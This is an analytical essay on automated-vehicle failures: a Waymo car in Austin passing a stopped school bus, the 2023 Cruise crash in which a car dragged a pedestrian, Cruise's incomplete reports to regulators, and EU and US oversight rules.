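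On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car's software then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. There was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The report does not give a cause.

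Markey's office suggests that a slow connection may have given the agent outdated information. An ordinary delay can't explain the mistake. The car had already stopped for the bus, and the bus's arms were still out when the car drove on, so the video would have had to be several seconds old. The agent was in the United States, so the incident is not evidence about Waymo's staff abroad, whom the same office criticises for lacking US driving licences.

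The question may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could answer either. If the questions had been separate, the software could have compared each answer with what its own cameras showed. The four vehicles that passed the bus before the agent replied may also have misled the agent.

The car could also have treated the answer as evidence instead of as a decision. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 0.9, and agents wrongly answer "No" for 5% of buses with active signals and rightly answer "No" for 95% of the rest. After a "No", the probability is

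(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer. If there is a one-in-three chance that children are crossing, the car should wait or ask a second agent. It should rely on one agent's answer alone only if the software's own estimate was close to even or agents almost never make this mistake.

A month before the incident, Waymo had told regulators it was recalling 3,067 cars to update their software, after federal officials began examining similar cases. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further case in Austin on 25 March.

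### What the Cruise car concluded

In Austin, a person answered the software's query incorrectly. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, acted on its software's wrong conclusion before anyone could be consulted.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into one timeline. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. Times in the table start from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

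| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, with her underneath |
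| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. Koopman reads Exponent's calculations as showing that it could have avoided her by braking the moment she entered the lane. The car was then 6.6 metres away, travelling at 8.2 metres per second. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 4.2 metres, so the brakes would have had to take effect within about 0.3 seconds.

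There is much less doubt about the second movement, which Exponent traced through the software.

1. The collision software registered an impact and looked up where nearby objects had been just before it. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar could see only her raised leg. The recorded position was wrong, and the software concluded that something had hit the car's side.
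2. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have made an emergency stop. After a side collision, its instructions were to pull over in the outermost lane.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane. An error in its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software concluded that it still had to move.
4. The car pulled forward at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging her.
5. Her body made a wheel slip. The software detected the abnormal wheel movement and stopped the car, without concluding that anyone was underneath. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

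The car's left-hand camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software had her position wrong. In the terms of the chemical example, the car formed a wrong belief from a correct reading. Better recognition of people would not have fixed this fault, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

The software also acted as if its conclusion were certain. Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.1%. This car had lost track of a pedestrian a fraction of a second before it hit something, so the chance was far higher than 0.1%.

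Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. A Waymo car did so after hitting a student at low speed in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb. The student had minor injuries. The Cruise car stood still for a twentieth of a second, which gave nobody time to look at the video. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did.

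### How the dragging dropped out of the story

The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected while the car was still moving. According to notes that a Cruise employee took about a week later, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. This does not firmly support Koopman's inference that they knew about the dragging almost at once, because a person can see a car pull over without realising that someone is underneath, and Quinn Emanuel could not interview either worker. Fortune (2024) also reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

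Whatever they saw did not reach the people who had to explain the crash. The remote team labelled the crash a "minor collision", so Cruise's incident team first classified it as minor. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood behind the car, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging that night.

| Time | Message | Did it include the dragging? |
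|---|---|---|
| 2 Oct, seconds after the crash | Three-second video to remote staff | No |
| 2 Oct, 9:32 p.m. | 14-second video to remote staff | No |
| 3 Oct, 3:45 a.m. | Engineer's message to colleagues | Yes |
| 3 Oct, 6:28 a.m. | Full 45-second video posted to staff | Yes |
| 3 Oct, 10:30 a.m. | Video call with the federal road-safety regulator | Nobody mentioned it, and the video failed |
| 3 Oct, until the afternoon | Background statement to reporters | No; it claimed the car had stopped at once |
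| 3 Oct, 1:40 p.m. | Full video sent to the regulator | Yes |
| 3 Oct, 2:37 p.m. | One-day written report to the regulator | No |
| 10 Oct | Ten-day written report | No |
| 2 Nov | 30-day written report | Yes |

The full video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified staff only after processing all the car's other data. By the time of the call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In a meeting to prepare for the call, a company lawyer described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue". The team planned to play the video without describing what it showed, and to answer questions.

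In effect, this plan was to send a raw reading and let the receiver interpret it. The connection kept failing, and the regulators did not see the video clearly or in full. Nobody from Cruise checked what the regulators had understood. At the end, the regulators thanked the team and said the video was worth a thousand words, which showed that they had received something but not that they knew the car had moved.

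One exchange in the call was misleading in a different way. A regulator asked whether the remote staff and the sensors could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and a Cruise engineer answered yes to both. The camera had recorded her legs, but the software had never identified that she was there. A regulator could reasonably have taken the answer to mean that it had.

The written reports failed for more ordinary reasons. NHTSA's rules called for details of what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report, and a senior lawyer and the communications director had to approve it. A week later, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning there was no news of the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal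 took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA there were no updates. The agent's "No" in Austin was ambiguous in the same way.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's staff believed they had played the department the full video, again over a poor connection, but investigators could not establish which video the staff had shown. City officials had a working connection the same afternoon, and they saw the car move, asked about it and had a full discussion.

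Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm had interviewed no regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that its clients included Cruise and General Motors. Its conclusion now looks weaker, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise kept to the terms. NHTSA separately imposed a penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports (Chapman 2024, *NHTSA*).

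The company stood to benefit from what it left out. Its executives were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. The company told reporters the truth about the Nissan's human driver but also made a false claim about its own car.

### European rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the closest European law comes to a rule on how people use a machine's reports. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

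Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026. According to the law firm VdA, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI that is built into products or serves as their safety component from 2 August 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same 2027 date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

Many robots will fall outside Article 14 even then. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the same reform removed products under the EU's Machinery Regulation from the direct application of the AI Act. The stated reason is to avoid overlap. The European Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, which replace an older directive in January 2027. Road vehicles already had a similar arrangement. Until the Commission acts, manufacturers may rely on standards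 written for the AI Act. The French workplace-safety body EUROGIP notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet, although the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply.

Whether a robot's reporting software counts as high-risk can also depend on how its maker describes it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrows the term "safety component", which decides whether many systems are high-risk. Software has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for user assistance or convenience. Software sold with a scouting robot to warn people about chemicals would seem to be covered. If the maker sold the same software as a general aid for operators, it could argue that the software is not covered, although people would rely on it in the same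 way.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use. But the Act sets no maximum error rate, and it does not require each report to include a confidence level, the age of the reading or the dangers that the sensor cannot detect. An overall accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter, as it did for the slanted robot whose only errors were missed dangers.

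Robot-safety standards mostly concern the robot's body. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, covers dangers such as an arm that strikes or crushes someone. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, also covers harm from a robot's wrong decisions. Neither sets a limit on how often a robot's reports to people may be wrong.

### American rules

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Two industry documents partly fill the gap. Aurora says it follows the first, a 2023 best-practice guide from an industry consortium that covers the training of remote staff and leaves every manoeuvre to the car's software. The second, SAE J3016, is a widely used set of definitions for automated driving. It defines the "minimal risk condition" that the Cruise car pulled over to reach. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop,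 which need not be the safest option, and that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting has the force of law. It covers crashes that cause injury or property damage if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. In 2023, companies had one day to file a first report. A 2025 amendment extended this to five days for serious crashes. The order led to the penalties against Cruise, so companies have a reason to describe a crash fully.

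But the order requires a report only if there is a crash. It does not cover a car misreading a scene, or a remote worker giving it a wrong answer, if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. The Waymo car in Austin passed the bus without hitting anyone. The school district, whose bus had its own cameras, reported the incident.
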